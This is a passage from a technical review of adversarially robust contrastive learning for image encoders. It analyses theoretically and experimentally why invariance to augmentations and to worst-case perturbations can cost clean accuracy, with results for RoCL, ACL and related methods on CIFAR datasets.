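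Real encoders are only approximately invariant, so the error can appear under attack instead of on clean inputs. If the representation moves by at most $\rho$ within the budget, $f(x)$ and $f(x')$ can be up to $2\rho$ apart, and a linear probe with large enough weights may separate them, which preserves clean accuracy. But the probe gives the midpoint between $x$ and $x'$ a single label, so it will misclassify one of the two when an attacker moves that input to the midpoint.

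At the budgets used in most experiments, the loss of accuracy cannot be explained by overlap between the neighbourhoods of differently labelled images in the dataset. The closest CIFAR-10 training images of different classes are 0.212 apart, so their neighbourhoods would first meet at a budget of about 27/255, more than three times the usual 8/255. For SVHN the figure is about 12/255. RoCL's loss of 7.5 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 must have another source, such as limited data, the training method or brittle features of the kind Tsipras and colleagues describe. Strong cropping and colour distortion, however, create much larger neighbourhoods than pixel perturbations do, and can erase the separation between classes.

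Robustness also constrains an encoder more than a classifier. A robust classifier's scores may vary within the perturbation budget as long as the correct class still has the highest score. Adversarial contrastive training pushes the whole representation to stay nearly constant within that budget, and it has no labels to indicate which small differences between images matter for the classes.

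## Mathematical arguments specific to contrastive learning: what invariance discards

Contrastive training has no labels, so unlike supervised training it does not penalise an encoder for losing information that separates the classes. Its loss rewards the encoder for ignoring whatever differs between two views of an image, so the choice of augmentations largely determines which tasks the encoder can later support. Theorists have proved that clean accuracy can fall to chance when the augmentations suit the task badly. The results on small adversarial perturbations are weaker, because they give upper bounds on a classifier's robustness or loss, and neither kind of bound proves that robustness reduces clean accuracy.

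### Inputs with a shape and a colour

Suppose each input consists of two bits, a shape (circle or square) and a colour (red or blue), and all four combinations are equally likely. The augmentation keeps the shape and redraws the colour at random, so the two views of a red circle might be a red circle and a blue one.

A perfectly aligned encoder gives both views in every positive pair the same representation. Red and blue circles occur together as positive pairs, so

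$$f(\text{circle},\text{red}) = f(\text{circle},\text{blue}),$$

and the same holds for squares. The representation therefore depends on shape alone. The negatives in the contrastive loss keep circles and squares apart, so a linear probe scores 100% on a task that asks for the shape. On a task that asks for the colour it scores 50%, which is chance. A larger classifier or more labelled examples would not help, because the representation no longer contains the colour. An encoder that simply copied both bits would score 100% on both tasks, so the same invariance costs nothing on one task and 50 points on the other.

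Real training minimises the contrastive loss, which does not always demand perfect alignment. Code the two bits as $s, c = \pm 1$ and consider encoders that output $(as, bc)$ with $a^2 + b^2 = 1$, so that $b$ measures how strongly the representation depends on colour. With very many negatives, the InfoNCE loss is, up to a constant,

$$-\frac{a^2 + \kappa b^2}{\tau} + \log\cosh\frac{a^2}{\tau} + \log\cosh\frac{b^2}{\tau},$$

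where $\kappa$ is the average product of the two colours in a positive pair. If the augmentation always redraws the colour, $\kappa = 0$ and the loss is lowest at $b = 0$, whatever the temperature. But if positive pairs share their colour 75% of the time, $\kappa = 0.5$, and at a temperature of 0.5 the loss is lowest at $b^2 \approx 0.22$. A linear probe can then read the colour perfectly. An augmentation that changes a feature only some of the time may leave that feature usable.

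An attacker who could change the colour would always choose the one that differs from the partner's, which makes $\kappa = -1$ and pushes $b$ back to zero. At the usual budgets, no attacker can turn a red object blue, but some features are weak enough to overwrite. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, an encoder that is exactly invariant within the budget has to drop all the weak features, which lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

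The argument applies only to the vector on which the loss is computed, which in SimCLR is the output of the projection head. The head can drop the colour while the encoder's representation still holds it, so a real encoder may keep information that the loss does not reward it for keeping.

### Views that share what the task needs

In *What Makes for Good Views for Contrastive Learning?*, Tian, Sun and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment much like the shape-and-colour case. They made videos of handwritten digits moving across a photograph, so each frame had three factors: the digit, its position and the class of the background. One view was a sequence of past frames, and the other was a single image that shared only chosen factors with the video. After contrastive training, they froze the encoder and trained a linear layer for each of three tasks.

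| Factors shared by the two views | Digit error (%) | Background error (%) | Position error (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 16.8 | 88.6 | 13.6 |
| Background | 88.6 | 51.7 | 16.1 |
| Position | 57.9 | 87.6 | 3.95 |
| Digit and position | 14.5 | 88.9 | 13.7 |
| All three | 88.8 | 56.3 | 16.2 |
| None (network trained with labels) | 3.4 | 45.3 | 0.93 |

With ten classes, guessing gives an error of 90%. When the views shared only the digit, the encoder kept almost nothing about the background, as the shape-and-colour argument predicts. More surprisingly, when the views shared all three factors, including the digit, the digit error was close to chance. Tian and colleagues suggest that the background carries the most information and is enough on its own to match the views, so the encoder uses it as a shortcut. An encoder may therefore not learn a feature even when the views share it.

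Their theory starts from two definitions. An encoder $f_1$ of view $v_1$ is sufficient if it keeps everything $v_1$ reveals about the other view, that is, if $I(v_1;v_2) = I(f_1(v_1);v_2)$, where $I$ is mutual information. It is minimal if no other sufficient encoder keeps less information about $v_1$. They prove that if both encoders are minimal and sufficient, the best views for a task with label $y$ are those that solve

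$$\min_{v_1,v_2} I(v_1;v_2)\quad\text{subject to}\quad I(v_1;y)=I(v_2;y)=I(x;y).$$

The views should share as little information as possible while each still contains everything the input $x$ reveals about the label. Accuracy suffers if the views share less information than the task needs. If they share more, the encoder also keeps irrelevant details, which can make the classifier generalise worse.

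In the shape-and-colour case, the two views share one bit, the shape, which is ideal for the shape task. The colour task also needs one bit, so the views share the right amount of information, but they share the shape instead of the colour. The constraint fails for this task because $I(v_1;y) = 0$.

Tian and colleagues saw both kinds of failure with photographs. They used two 64-pixel patches of the same photograph as views and increased the offset between them from 64 to 384 pixels. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 and on STL-10, another set of small photographs, rose until the offset reached 128 pixels and then fell. They plotted accuracy against an InfoNCE estimate of the shared information, which is a doubtful measure, but the rise and fall with distance doesn't depend on it.

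The constraint in the theorem involves the label. Tian and colleagues tried to do without labels. They trained a network to recolour images so that the colour channels, used as separate views, shared as little information as possible. For red, green and blue channels, recolouring gave 82.4% accuracy on STL-10, compared with 81.5% for the original channels, and the results varied widely between runs. For channels that already separate brightness from colour, it lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 84.3%. When they also required each view to support classification of 5,000 labelled images, accuracy rose to 86.0% for the first set of channels and 87.0% for the second. In most cases the version without labels had removed information that the classifier needed.

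*Rethinking Minimal Sufficient Representation in Contrastive Learning* (2022) also criticizes the theorem's assumptions, calling it "overly idealistic" to assume that views share almost all the information relevant to later tasks. It argues that contrastive encoders can overfit to what the views share, and proposes raising the mutual information between the representation and the input. That would help on the colour task but would weaken the invariance that the augmentation was meant to create.

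### Averaging out what the augmentation varies

*The Trade-off between Universality and Label Efficiency of Representations from Contrastive Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proves a general version of the shape-and-colour argument. In its model, hidden features generate each input. The augmentation leaves some of these features, $z_R$, unchanged and resamples the others, $z_U$, for each view.

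They first take a simplified contrastive loss with one positive $x^+$ and one negative $x^-$, namely $-\phi(x)^\top(\phi(x^+)-\phi(x^-))$, where $\phi$ is the encoder. Once $z_R$ is fixed, $x$ and $x^+$ are independent draws, so the average of $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x^+)$ is $\|\phi_{z_R}\|^2$, where $\phi_{z_R}$ is the representation averaged over everything the augmentation varies. The negative is independent of $x$, so the average of $\phi(x)^\top\phi(x^-)$ is $\|\phi_0\|^2$, where $\phi_0$ is the mean representation of all inputs. Hence

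$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\phi(x)^\top(\phi(x^+)-\phi(x^-))\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi_{z_R}-\phi_0\|^2 .$$

Minimising the loss therefore maximises the variance of the averaged representation. Principal component analysis, a standard method for compressing data, also maximises variance, using linear functions to find the directions in which data vary most. For the encoder $(as, bc)$ with colour redrawn at random, averaging removes the colour term and leaves a variance of $a^2$. Weight on colour adds nothing to this variance, so the best choice is $a = 1$.

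For more realistic losses, including the logistic loss, Shi and colleagues prove that the best encoder does not depend on $z_U$. They assume that all representations have the same length, that the input determines $z_R$, and that the encoders satisfy a mild smoothness condition. The best encoder also retains each feature in $z_R$, but only if the permitted length is large enough. The required length is smaller for features that often differ between inputs that otherwise agree. If the permitted length is small, the encoder keeps these features first and may drop those that differ less often, even though the augmentation never changes them.

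The trade-off in the paper's title concerns the pre-training data, with the augmentations held fixed. Suppose $T$ tasks share a set of features, and each task also has private features. An encoder trained on one task's data keeps that task's features at full strength. An encoder trained on an even mixture keeps every task's features but gives the private ones less weight. In an example with linear data, where common and private features are equally numerous and equally important, the mixed encoder shrinks each private feature by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$. With four tasks, the private features are half as large and the bound on classification error doubles, so a classifier needs about four times as many labelled examples for the same guarantee.

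Shi and colleagues prove only one half of this trade-off. The specialised encoder discards the private features of other tasks, so its error on those tasks has a lower bound that no amount of labelled data can overcome. The claim that the mixed encoder does worse on the target task rests on comparing two upper bounds, so it needs support from experiments.

They trained an 18-layer network with MoCo v2, another contrastive method, first on images similar to CIFAR-10 and then on increasingly varied collections. As they added house numbers, traffic signs and small ImageNet images, the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-10 fell from 88.41% to 85.18%, 82.07% and finally 75.64%. When they fine-tuned the whole network with labels, accuracy fell only from 93.58% to 92.92%, so fine-tuning recovered most of the 12.8-point loss under the probe. The encoder may still have contained the features in a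 weakened form, or fine-tuning may have learned them again from the labels, and we can't tell which from these figures. The experiment involved no attacker, but it is a reason not to treat a fall in linear-probe accuracy as proof that information has been lost.

### Low contrastive loss with poor accuracy

An encoder can fail even when the augmentations preserve every useful feature. Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, give an extreme example. Suppose the encoder maps all views of an image to the same point on a sphere, but places different images at random. Positive pairs match perfectly and the points are evenly spread, so the contrastive loss is minimal. But images of the same class are no closer together than images of different classes, and for a large dataset with $K$ classes the accuracy is close to $1/K$.

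Torralba and Weiss (2026), in *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images*, study a less artificial case with three augmentations: crops that wrap around the edges of the image, changes of brightness and contrast, and a blur that removes all detail finer than some limit. They assume that the images have stationary statistics, meaning that no part of the frame differs systematically from any other. Their simplified loss equals InfoNCE, up to a constant, when the representations are normally distributed and the batch is infinitely large.

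Under these conditions they could write down an optimal representation by hand. It splits the image into waves of different frequencies, as a Fourier transform does, and records

$$y_i(x) = \frac{|x^F[k_i]|^2}{g(k_i)},$$

where $|x^F[k_i]|^2$ is the power of the wave with frequency $k_i$ in the image and $g(k_i)$ is its average power over the dataset. A final step rescales the vector to length 1. Wrapping crops shift the waves without changing their power, and the blur leaves all frequencies below its limit alone. Leaving out the image's overall brightness and rescaling the vector take care of the remaining augmentations, so positive pairs match exactly. For large images the powers are almost independent, and dividing by $g(k_i)$ gives them equal variance, which makes the representations spread out as evenly as the loss requires.

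The result holds for any set of frequencies below the blur's limit, and for pictures of random noise as well as photographs. Torralba and Weiss conclude that there is no reason to expect such a representation to be particularly useful for recognition. Rotating an image by 180 degrees leaves the power of every wave unchanged, so the representation cannot distinguish a 6 from the 9 made by rotating it. The augmentations never make the two digits look the same, and another encoder with an equally low loss might tell them apart. By contrast, every perfectly aligned encoder loses detail finer than the blur.

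Torralba and Weiss argue that useful features require harder augmentations. When they add noise and allow any blur, a convolutional network with one hidden layer can no longer be fully invariant. Its best filters are still waves, but the frequencies it should keep now depend on the images, and it has to leave some out. Augmentation-overlap theory describes this constructive role of augmentations in terms of classes.

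### Too little overlap and too much

The contrastive loss only trains the encoder to match views of the same image. According to Zhang, Wang and Wang, different images of a class are also grouped together because they have views in common. For example, crops of two different cars may both show little more than a tyre. If the encoder places each car close to its own crops, and the crops are nearly identical, the cars end up close together too.

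They describe this with a graph in which each image is a point and an edge joins two images that can produce the same view. If the representations of two views of one image are never more than $\varepsilon$ apart, images linked by a short chain of edges must also be close. Let $D$ be the largest radius of the graph within any class, $\alpha$ a limit on the probability that two views in a positive pair belong to different classes, and $M$ the number of negatives. If each class forms a connected graph, then

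$$L_{\mathrm{class}} \;\le\; L_{\mathrm{contr}} + 2D\varepsilon + 4\sqrt{\alpha} + \frac{e}{\sqrt{M}},$$

where $L_{\mathrm{contr}}$ is the contrastive loss and $L_{\mathrm{class}}$ the loss of a classifier that compares each representation with the mean of each class. Both losses are rescaled so that the numbers of negatives and classes do not affect them. A similar expression bounds $L_{\mathrm{class}}$ from below.

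The inequality shows which quantities matter, but it is too loose to predict accuracy. With ten classes, $L_{\mathrm{class}}$ is 0 when the representations carry no information about the class and about −0.93 when the classes are perfectly separated. If just 1% of positive pairs contain examples from different classes, the term $4\sqrt{\alpha}$ is 0.4, more than two-fifths of that range.

To study augmentation strength, Zhang, Wang and Wang place the images of each class evenly around a centre and augment them by adding random noise of size up to $r$. If $r$ is smaller than the smallest distance between two images, no two images share a view, so the graph has no edges and the encoder may scatter the images at random, as in their extreme example. As $r$ grows, edges appear within each class until its graph is connected. Once $r$ reaches half the distance between two class centres, images of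 different classes start to share views.

If images from two classes, such as a cat and a dog, can produce the same view, a perfectly aligned encoder gives them the same representation, so a classifier must misclassify one of them. Overlapping perturbation budgets force an error for the same reason. The error follows from the alignment itself. The inequality above does not prove it, because a larger $\alpha$ only widens the gap between the upper and lower bounds.

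In high dimensions, plain noise must be very strong to connect the images of a class, and noise that strong can also change what an image shows. Zhang, Wang and Wang see this as a reason to use crops and colour changes, which can make two images of a class look alike without destroying their content.

They tested the theory on CIFAR-10 by varying the share of the image area that a random crop keeps. To build the graph, they made 20 augmented copies of each image in a random subset of the test set and joined two images if any of their copies had sufficiently similar representations.

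| Share of the image area in each crop | Linear accuracy (%) | Edges in the graph |
|---|---|---|
| 99–100% | 25 | Almost none |
| 8–100% | 75 | 96.4% within a class |
| 1–3% | 29 | 87.6% between classes |

The smallest crops are only three to six pixels wide. With ten equally common classes, about 90% of random pairs belong to different classes, so a figure of 87.6% means the edges contained almost no information about class.

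The pattern fits the theory, but the measurement is indirect. The measured edges depend on distances between a trained network's representations, while the theory defines edges by identical views in image space. A network that represents images badly could produce edges between classes for reasons unrelated to overlap. Three crop settings are also too few to show which strength is best, a question that later experiments on augmentation examine in more detail.

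The overlap between views of different images isn't enough to determine whether an augmentation is too strong. Zhang, Wang and Wang measured how often a view was at least as close to a view of another image as to the farthest view of its own image. This rate kept rising as the crops became stronger, while accuracy rose and then fell. The rate doesn't use labels, so it can't distinguish a crop that makes two cat images overlap from one that makes a cat image overlap with a dog image.

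### Information that survives an attack

Random augmentations can merge classes because they alter images so heavily. To study small worst-case perturbations, Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, ask how much information a representation still carries when an attacker may move every input by up to $\epsilon$. For an encoder $g$ they define its vulnerability as

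$$\mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g) = I(X;g(X)) - \inf_{X'} I(X';g(X')),$$

where $X'$ ranges over all distributions of inputs that such an attacker can produce. The definition needs no labels.

Their main theorem applies when all classes in the label set $\mathcal{Y}$ are equally likely. It says that every classifier built on the representation $Z = g(X)$ has a robust error of at least

$$1 - \frac{I(X;Z) - \mathrm{RV}_\epsilon(g) + \log 2}{\log|\mathcal{Y}|}.$$

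Suppose there are ten classes and a representation has 2.3 nats of information about clean inputs (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If an attacker can reduce this by 1.2 nats, 1.1 remain, and any classifier using the representation has a robust error of at least $1 - (1.1 + 0.69)/2.30$, or about 22%.

This theorem gives a lower bound on error under attack. It shows that a vulnerable encoder cannot support a robust classifier, but leaves open whether a robust encoder must be less accurate on clean inputs. The bound is also vacuous for most useful encoders, because it counts all information about the image, whether or not it concerns the class. With ten classes, the bound drops to zero once 1.61 nats remain under attack, and an encoder that could tell 50,000 equally likely images apart would carry 10.8 nats.

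Zhu and colleagues propose training encoders to maximise the information that remains under attack, which can reduce the information retained on clean inputs. Suppose one encoder retains 2.3 nats on clean inputs and 1.1 under attack, and another retains 2.0 and 1.9. The second scores higher on the training objective, although it retains less information about clean images. A third encoder with 2.3 and 2.2 would score higher still, with no loss of clean information. The theorem does not establish whether such an encoder exists, which depends on the data.

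They obtain a tighter link for two normally distributed classes and an encoder that outputs a single bit. In this case, low vulnerability guarantees that the best classifier's robust error is only slightly higher than its clean error, though both errors could still be large.

### Why an upper bound cannot establish a trade-off

Tran, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Bounds for Robust Contrastive Learning*, connect the contrastive loss directly to a classifier's loss under attack. Their first bound has the form

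$$L_{\mathrm{adv}} \;\le\; \sqrt{L_{\mathrm{contr}} + A}\;\Big(1 + \max_{a}\sqrt{D(a)}\Big).$$

Here $L_{\mathrm{adv}}$ is the adversarial loss of the best linear classifier on the encoder, defined as the average square root of its cross-entropy under attack. $L_{\mathrm{contr}}$ is the contrastive loss on clean inputs, and $A$ depends on the number and weighting of the negatives. $D(a)$ measures how far an attack $a$ shifts the overall distribution of representations. Another bound replaces the clean contrastive loss with one in which an attacker perturbs one member of each positive pair. The final result is a weighted average of the two kinds of bound, so it contains both the clean and the adversarial contrastive loss.

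Tran and colleagues conclude that lowering the clean contrastive loss should help robustness as well as clean accuracy. The bound supports this only if the shift $D$ does not grow as the loss falls. If the quantity under the first square root is 0.64 and the largest $D$ is 0.25, the bound is $0.8 \times 1.5 = 1.2$. If training lowers 0.64 to 0.49 but the largest $D$ rises to 1, the bound increases to $0.7 \times 2 = 1.4$. The inequality therefore does not show whether robustness and clean accuracy conflict.

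An upper bound only limits how large an error can be. If theory limits an ordinary encoder's clean error to 10% and a robust encoder's to 20%, the actual errors could be 8% and 5%, making the robust encoder more accurate. Proving a trade-off requires a lower bound on the clean error of every sufficiently robust encoder, and an example of a less robust encoder that has a lower error than that bound. The bounds of Tran and colleagues do not have this form, but the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues does for their artificial task, as does the argument about colour for random augmentation.

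Their theorems also assume that the two inputs in a positive pair are drawn independently from the same class. In practice the classes are unknown, so training pairs two views of one image. In the shape-and-colour case, the assumption would mean pairing inputs of the same shape for the shape task and inputs of the same colour for the colour task. The paired inputs would then always share the information needed for the task, which rules out the main way contrastive training loses that information.

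The experiments give more direct support for including the clean loss. Tran and colleagues trained 18-layer networks with an adversarial contrastive loss and gradually increased the weight of an added clean contrastive loss. Clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 both rose, whether they trained the linear layer on clean or attacked images, but with TRADES, a gain in one came with a loss in the other.

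Their full method, GSA-RSL, adds two parts. One favours weights where small changes barely raise the clean loss. The other trains a small network to distinguish clean from attacked representations and trains the encoder to make them indistinguishable. The table gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy under AutoAttack with an attack budget of 8/255, both in per cent and measured with a linear probe trained on clean images.

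| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 76.35 / 34.23 | 37.30 / 13.69 |
| GSA-RSL | 85.08 / 38.60 | 54.21 / 14.37 |
| AdvCL | 86.53 / 39.76 | 49.62 / 16.54 |
| AdvCL with GSA-RSL | 90.03 / 40.82 | 57.09 / 16.81 |

Most of the improvement over RoCL seems to come from the clean loss. With only the clean and adversarial losses, the method already reached 84.44% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 40.91% robust accuracy under PGD, compared with 38.52% robust accuracy for RoCL. Adding the other two parts of the method raised clean accuracy by 0.6 points and robust accuracy by 0.8. When Tran and colleagues applied their method to ACL, which already trains on both clean and attacked images, clean accuracy rose by only 0.7 points.

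These comparisons show that some adversarial contrastive methods give up more clean accuracy than their robustness requires. They don't show that the remaining loss is zero, because the main comparisons include only robust encoders, not an ordinary one trained in the same way. The baseline is also uncertain, because Luo and colleagues measured a robust accuracy for RoCL eight points below the figure here, a difference almost twice GSA-RSL's improvement on CIFAR-10.

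## Experiments that train contrastive encoders adversarially from scratch

Theory does not settle how much clean accuracy a contrastive encoder loses when it is trained to withstand small worst-case perturbations. Researchers began to measure this loss in 2020, when Kim and colleagues published RoCL and Jiang and colleagues published ACL, two methods that later papers use as baselines. Encoders trained with the standard version of either method lose clean accuracy on small photographs, and how much they lose depends heavily on the attack, the normalisation layers and the final classifier.

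### How RoCL trains without labels

RoCL's attack needs no labels, because it only has to make the encoder mistake one photograph for another. Two random augmentations, of the kind SimCLR uses, first turn an image $x$ into the views $t(x)$ and $t'(x)$. PGD then perturbs $t(x)$ so that the encoder finds it less similar to $t'(x)$ and more similar to views of other images:

$$t(x)^{i+1} = \Pi_{B(t(x),\epsilon)}\Big(t(x)^{i} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla L_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x)^{i}, \{t'(x)\}, \{\mathrm{neg}\}\big)\Big)$$

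Here $L_{\mathrm{con}}$ is the contrastive loss, whose arguments are a view, its positives and its negatives, in that order. Kim and colleagues used seven steps of size 0.007, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, and limited the total perturbation to 0.0314, or about 8/255. The result is an attacked view, $t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}$.

Finally, the optimiser updates the encoder to lower

$$L_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x), \{t'(x),\, t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}\}, \{\mathrm{neg}\}\big) + \lambda\, L_{\mathrm{con}}\big(t(x)^{\mathrm{adv}}, \{t'(x)\}, \{\mathrm{neg}\}\big).$$

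The first term pulls $t(x)$ towards both the other clean view and its own attacked copy. The second term pulls the attacked copy towards the other clean view, with a weight $\lambda$ of only 1/256.

The first term adds the two positives together inside the logarithm, so a good match with the clean view can make up for a poor match with the attacked one. The formula therefore encourages robustness rather weakly. In the earlier example, the temperature is 0.5, and a view has similarity 0.9 to its partner and 0.1 and −0.2 to two negatives. If its similarity to its attacked copy is 0.3, the first term is 0.22. With the attacked copy as the only positive, the loss would be 0.71, and the gradient pulling that copy closer would be about eleven times as strong.

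The attack also does not use class labels. In a batch of 512 CIFAR-10 images, about a tenth of the negatives are from the same class as $x$, so the perturbation may only make one dog look like another. Part of the training then teaches the encoder to resist changes that would not have altered the predicted class.

### The loss compared with that of supervised training

Kim and colleagues trained ordinary and adversarial networks both with and without labels, so we can compare how much clean accuracy drops under adversarial training in each case. In the table, the drop is relative to SimCLR with a probe trained on clean images for contrastive encoders, and to ordinary training with labels for supervised networks. Robust accuracy is under PGD at 8/255, and all figures are in per cent or percentage points.

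| Dataset and network | Adversarial method | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 18 layers | RoCL, clean probe | 91.25 | 83.71 | 7.5 | 40.27 |
| | RoCL, attacked probe | 91.25 | 80.43 | 10.8 | 47.69 |
| | Supervised | 92.82 | 81.63 | 11.2 | 44.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 50 layers | RoCL, clean probe | 92.69 | 85.99 | 6.7 | 43.56 |
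| | RoCL, attacked probe | 92.69 | 80.79 | 11.9 | 45.33 |
| | Supervised | 93.12 | 84.03 | 9.1 | 46.76 |
| CIFAR-100, 18 layers | RoCL, clean probe | 57.46 | 56.13 | 1.3 | 19.31 |
| | RoCL, attacked probe | 57.46 | 51.82 | 5.6 | 26.27 |
| | Supervised | 71.35 | 53.97 | 17.4 | 20.09 |

With a probe trained on clean images, RoCL loses less clean accuracy than supervised adversarial training in all three settings. On CIFAR-10, however, it is three to four points less robust, and the TRADES experiments suggest that the last few points of robustness reduce clean accuracy the most. Training the probe on attacked images removes most of RoCL's advantage. The 18-layer RoCL encoder then loses almost as much clean accuracy as the supervised network and is three points more robust, while the 50-layer encoder loses more and is slightly less robust.

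On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 500 training images per class, RoCL loses 1.3 points of clean accuracy relative to SimCLR, while the adversarially trained supervised network loses 17.4 points relative to ordinary supervised training, at almost the same robustness. Most of this difference arises because ordinary supervised training started much higher, at 71.35% compared with SimCLR's 57.46%. The two robust models ended about two points apart in clean accuracy.

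Labels may have helped the ordinary supervised network exploit brittle features that SimCLR never learned and that adversarial training removed. Or SimCLR may have learned less from so few images per class, and so had less accuracy to lose. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and a small drop from a weak baseline is poor evidence that an encoder can become robust without losing much accuracy.

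The comparison with supervised training did not hold in a later test. On CIFAR-10, Luo and colleagues measured 84.35% clean accuracy and 46.23% robust accuracy under AutoAttack for supervised adversarial training, compared with 77.90% and 26.12% for RoCL. Their RoCL encoder for CIFAR-100 reached 42.93% clean accuracy, 13 points below the original figure, so the loss of 1.3 points on that dataset may not be reproducible.

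Kim and colleagues report no margins of error for these results. A drop of 7.5 points is probably too large to be noise, but the 0.4-point difference between the contrastive and supervised drops is too small to support a conclusion. All the images are only 32 pixels wide, so the results may not hold for larger photographs.

### How much robustness the accuracy bought

A loss of clean accuracy is easier to accept if the encoder becomes very robust, so the strength of the test attack matters here too. RoCL kept 40.27% accuracy under PGD but 77.35% under Carlini and Wagner's attack, so accuracy under a single attack is a poor measure of overall robustness. The later AutoAttack results come from separately trained RoCL encoders, so the attack does not explain the whole difference from the PGD result. Even the higher of them, Tran and colleagues' 34.23%, is six points below the original PGD figure.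 The drop in clean accuracy from SimCLR to RoCL therefore probably came with a smaller gain in robustness than the 2020 paper suggests.

Kim and colleagues also tested RoCL on types of perturbation that it had not been trained on. Some attacks limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of the change in each colour value, and others limited the total size of the changes. When that total was limited to 12, RoCL's accuracy was 76.17%, compared with 55.74% for the supervised adversarially trained network. Kim and colleagues conclude that keeping an image's identity stable is a more fundamental defence than training against class-level attacks.

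RoCL's accuracy fell by 17 points from its clean level, to 66.39%, against perturbations of Euclidean length 0.25. Doubling the length to 0.5 lowered it by only another 2.6 points, whereas the supervised network lost another 13. RoCL may be less sensitive to the larger perturbations, or PGD may have failed to exploit the larger budget. A stronger set of attacks would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

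### How the loss changes with the training attack

Kim and colleagues varied the perturbations used in training and kept the rest of RoCL the same. They tried aiming the attack at the original image instead of the second augmented view. They also replaced the contrastive loss in the attack with simpler measures of the distance between representations. The results are for the 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, again with PGD at 8/255.

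| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) | Clean accuracy lost against SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive loss, second view as target (standard RoCL) | 83.71 | 40.27 | 7.5 |
| Contrastive loss, original image as target | 87.96 | 36.60 | 3.3 |
| Mean squared error | 88.35 | 40.12 | 2.9 |
| Manhattan distance | 84.40 | 21.05 | 6.9 |
| Cosine similarity | 73.49 | 9.30 | 17.8 |

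Changing the target raises clean accuracy by about four points and lowers robust accuracy by about four. The attack based on mean squared error raises clean accuracy by 4.6 points and leaves robust accuracy almost unchanged, so RoCL could have avoided more than half of its loss in clean accuracy at this level of measured robustness. At a budget of 16/255, however, training with that attack gives 7.88% robust accuracy, against 9.55% with the standard contrastive attack. Kim and colleagues chose the contrastive attack because it gave the highest robust accuracy at both budgets. That was reasonable for their purpose, but it does not preserve the most clean accuracy.

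By contrast, the encoder trained with cosine similarity lost 17.8 points of clean accuracy and remained almost completely vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Adversarial training can therefore lower an encoder's clean accuracy without making it robust, and a drop in clean accuracy doesn't by itself show that the encoder has gained any useful invariance.

RoCL also improved with longer training. After 500 passes through the data, with the same batch size and the same $\lambda$, it had 82.12% clean and 38.05% robust accuracy. After 1,000 passes, and somewhat longer training of the linear layer, it reached 83.71% and 40.27%. Both measures were still rising, so part of the loss in accuracy after 500 passes came from incomplete training.

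In the same set of shorter runs, varying $\lambda$ between 1/16 and 1/512 gave clean accuracies from 82.05% to 83.00% and robust accuracies from 35.12% to 38.05%, with no steady trend. Differences of that size between two methods are weak evidence unless repeated runs confirm them.

The views used in training also affect the trade-off. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) reports that larger image patches made an adversarially trained SimCLR more robust but less accurate on clean images. An adversarial version of EMP-SSL, a related method that compares many patches of each image, balanced robustness and clean accuracy better.

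One of Kim and colleagues' results would nearly eliminate the trade-off if it held up. After training RoCL, they fine-tuned the 18-layer network adversarially with labels and kept a contrastive loss in the objective. The network reached 91.34% clean accuracy, matching SimCLR, and 49.66% robust accuracy. Without the contrastive loss, the same fine-tuning gave 80.26% clean and 40.77% robust accuracy.

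The 50-layer network, however, reached only 84.67% clean accuracy with the first recipe, and its robust accuracy was 52.44%. Every other method that Kim and colleagues tested on both networks had higher clean accuracy with 50 layers than with 18. The 91.34% figure is thus an outlier from a single experiment and needs replication before anyone can treat it as an exception to the trade-off.

### ACL and its separate normalisation settings

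RoCL puts clean and attacked views into one loss. Jiang and colleagues asked which views should be compared with which, and tried three arrangements. If $\tilde{x}_i$ and $\tilde{x}_j$ are two augmented views of an image and $\delta_i$ and $\delta_j$ are perturbations that raise the contrastive loss $\ell$, the three objectives are:

- Adversarial-to-adversarial: $\ell(\tilde{x}_i+\delta_i,\ \tilde{x}_j+\delta_j)$, which compares only attacked views.
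- Adversarial-to-standard: $\ell(\tilde{x}_i+\delta_i,\ \tilde{x}_j)$, which compares an attacked view with a clean one.
- Dual stream: $\ell(\tilde{x}_i,\tilde{x}_j) + \ell(\tilde{x}_i+\delta_i,\ \tilde{x}_j+\delta_j)$, which compares clean views with each other and attacked views with each other, and gives both terms equal weight.

Later papers usually call the dual-stream version ACL. Jiang and colleagues trained it for 1,000 epochs, with five PGD steps per attack.

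The two arrangements that include clean views send both clean and attacked images, whose statistics differ, through the batch-normalisation layers. Suppose a signal has a mean of 0 on clean images and 2 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case. Normalising the two groups separately gives both a mean of 0. If a single layer normalises them together, the overall mean is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the next layer must handle clean signals centred on −0.71 and attacked ones centred on +0.71.

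ACL avoids this by using separate normalisation settings. Both sets use the same convolutional filters, which make up nearly all of the network, but switching settings in effect gives two different encoders. Under a clean probe, one has 91.02% clean accuracy and almost no robustness, and the other has 79.76% clean and 30.31% robust accuracy.

The 91.02% figure bears on whether robust training forces an encoder to discard information. The filters went through 1,000 passes of adversarial training, yet with the clean settings they supported almost the same clean accuracy as the SimCLR encoder of Kim and colleagues. A clean probe therefore did not need whatever information the filters discarded. The 11-point loss appears only with the adversarial settings.

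Part of that loss may come from the mismatch. In the example above, a clean image that passes through the adversarial settings reaches the next layer shifted by two standard deviations from the values that layer was trained on. The probe can adapt to such shifts in the final representation, but the frozen layers before it cannot. Jiang and colleagues did not test how much of the 11-point loss the mismatch explains.

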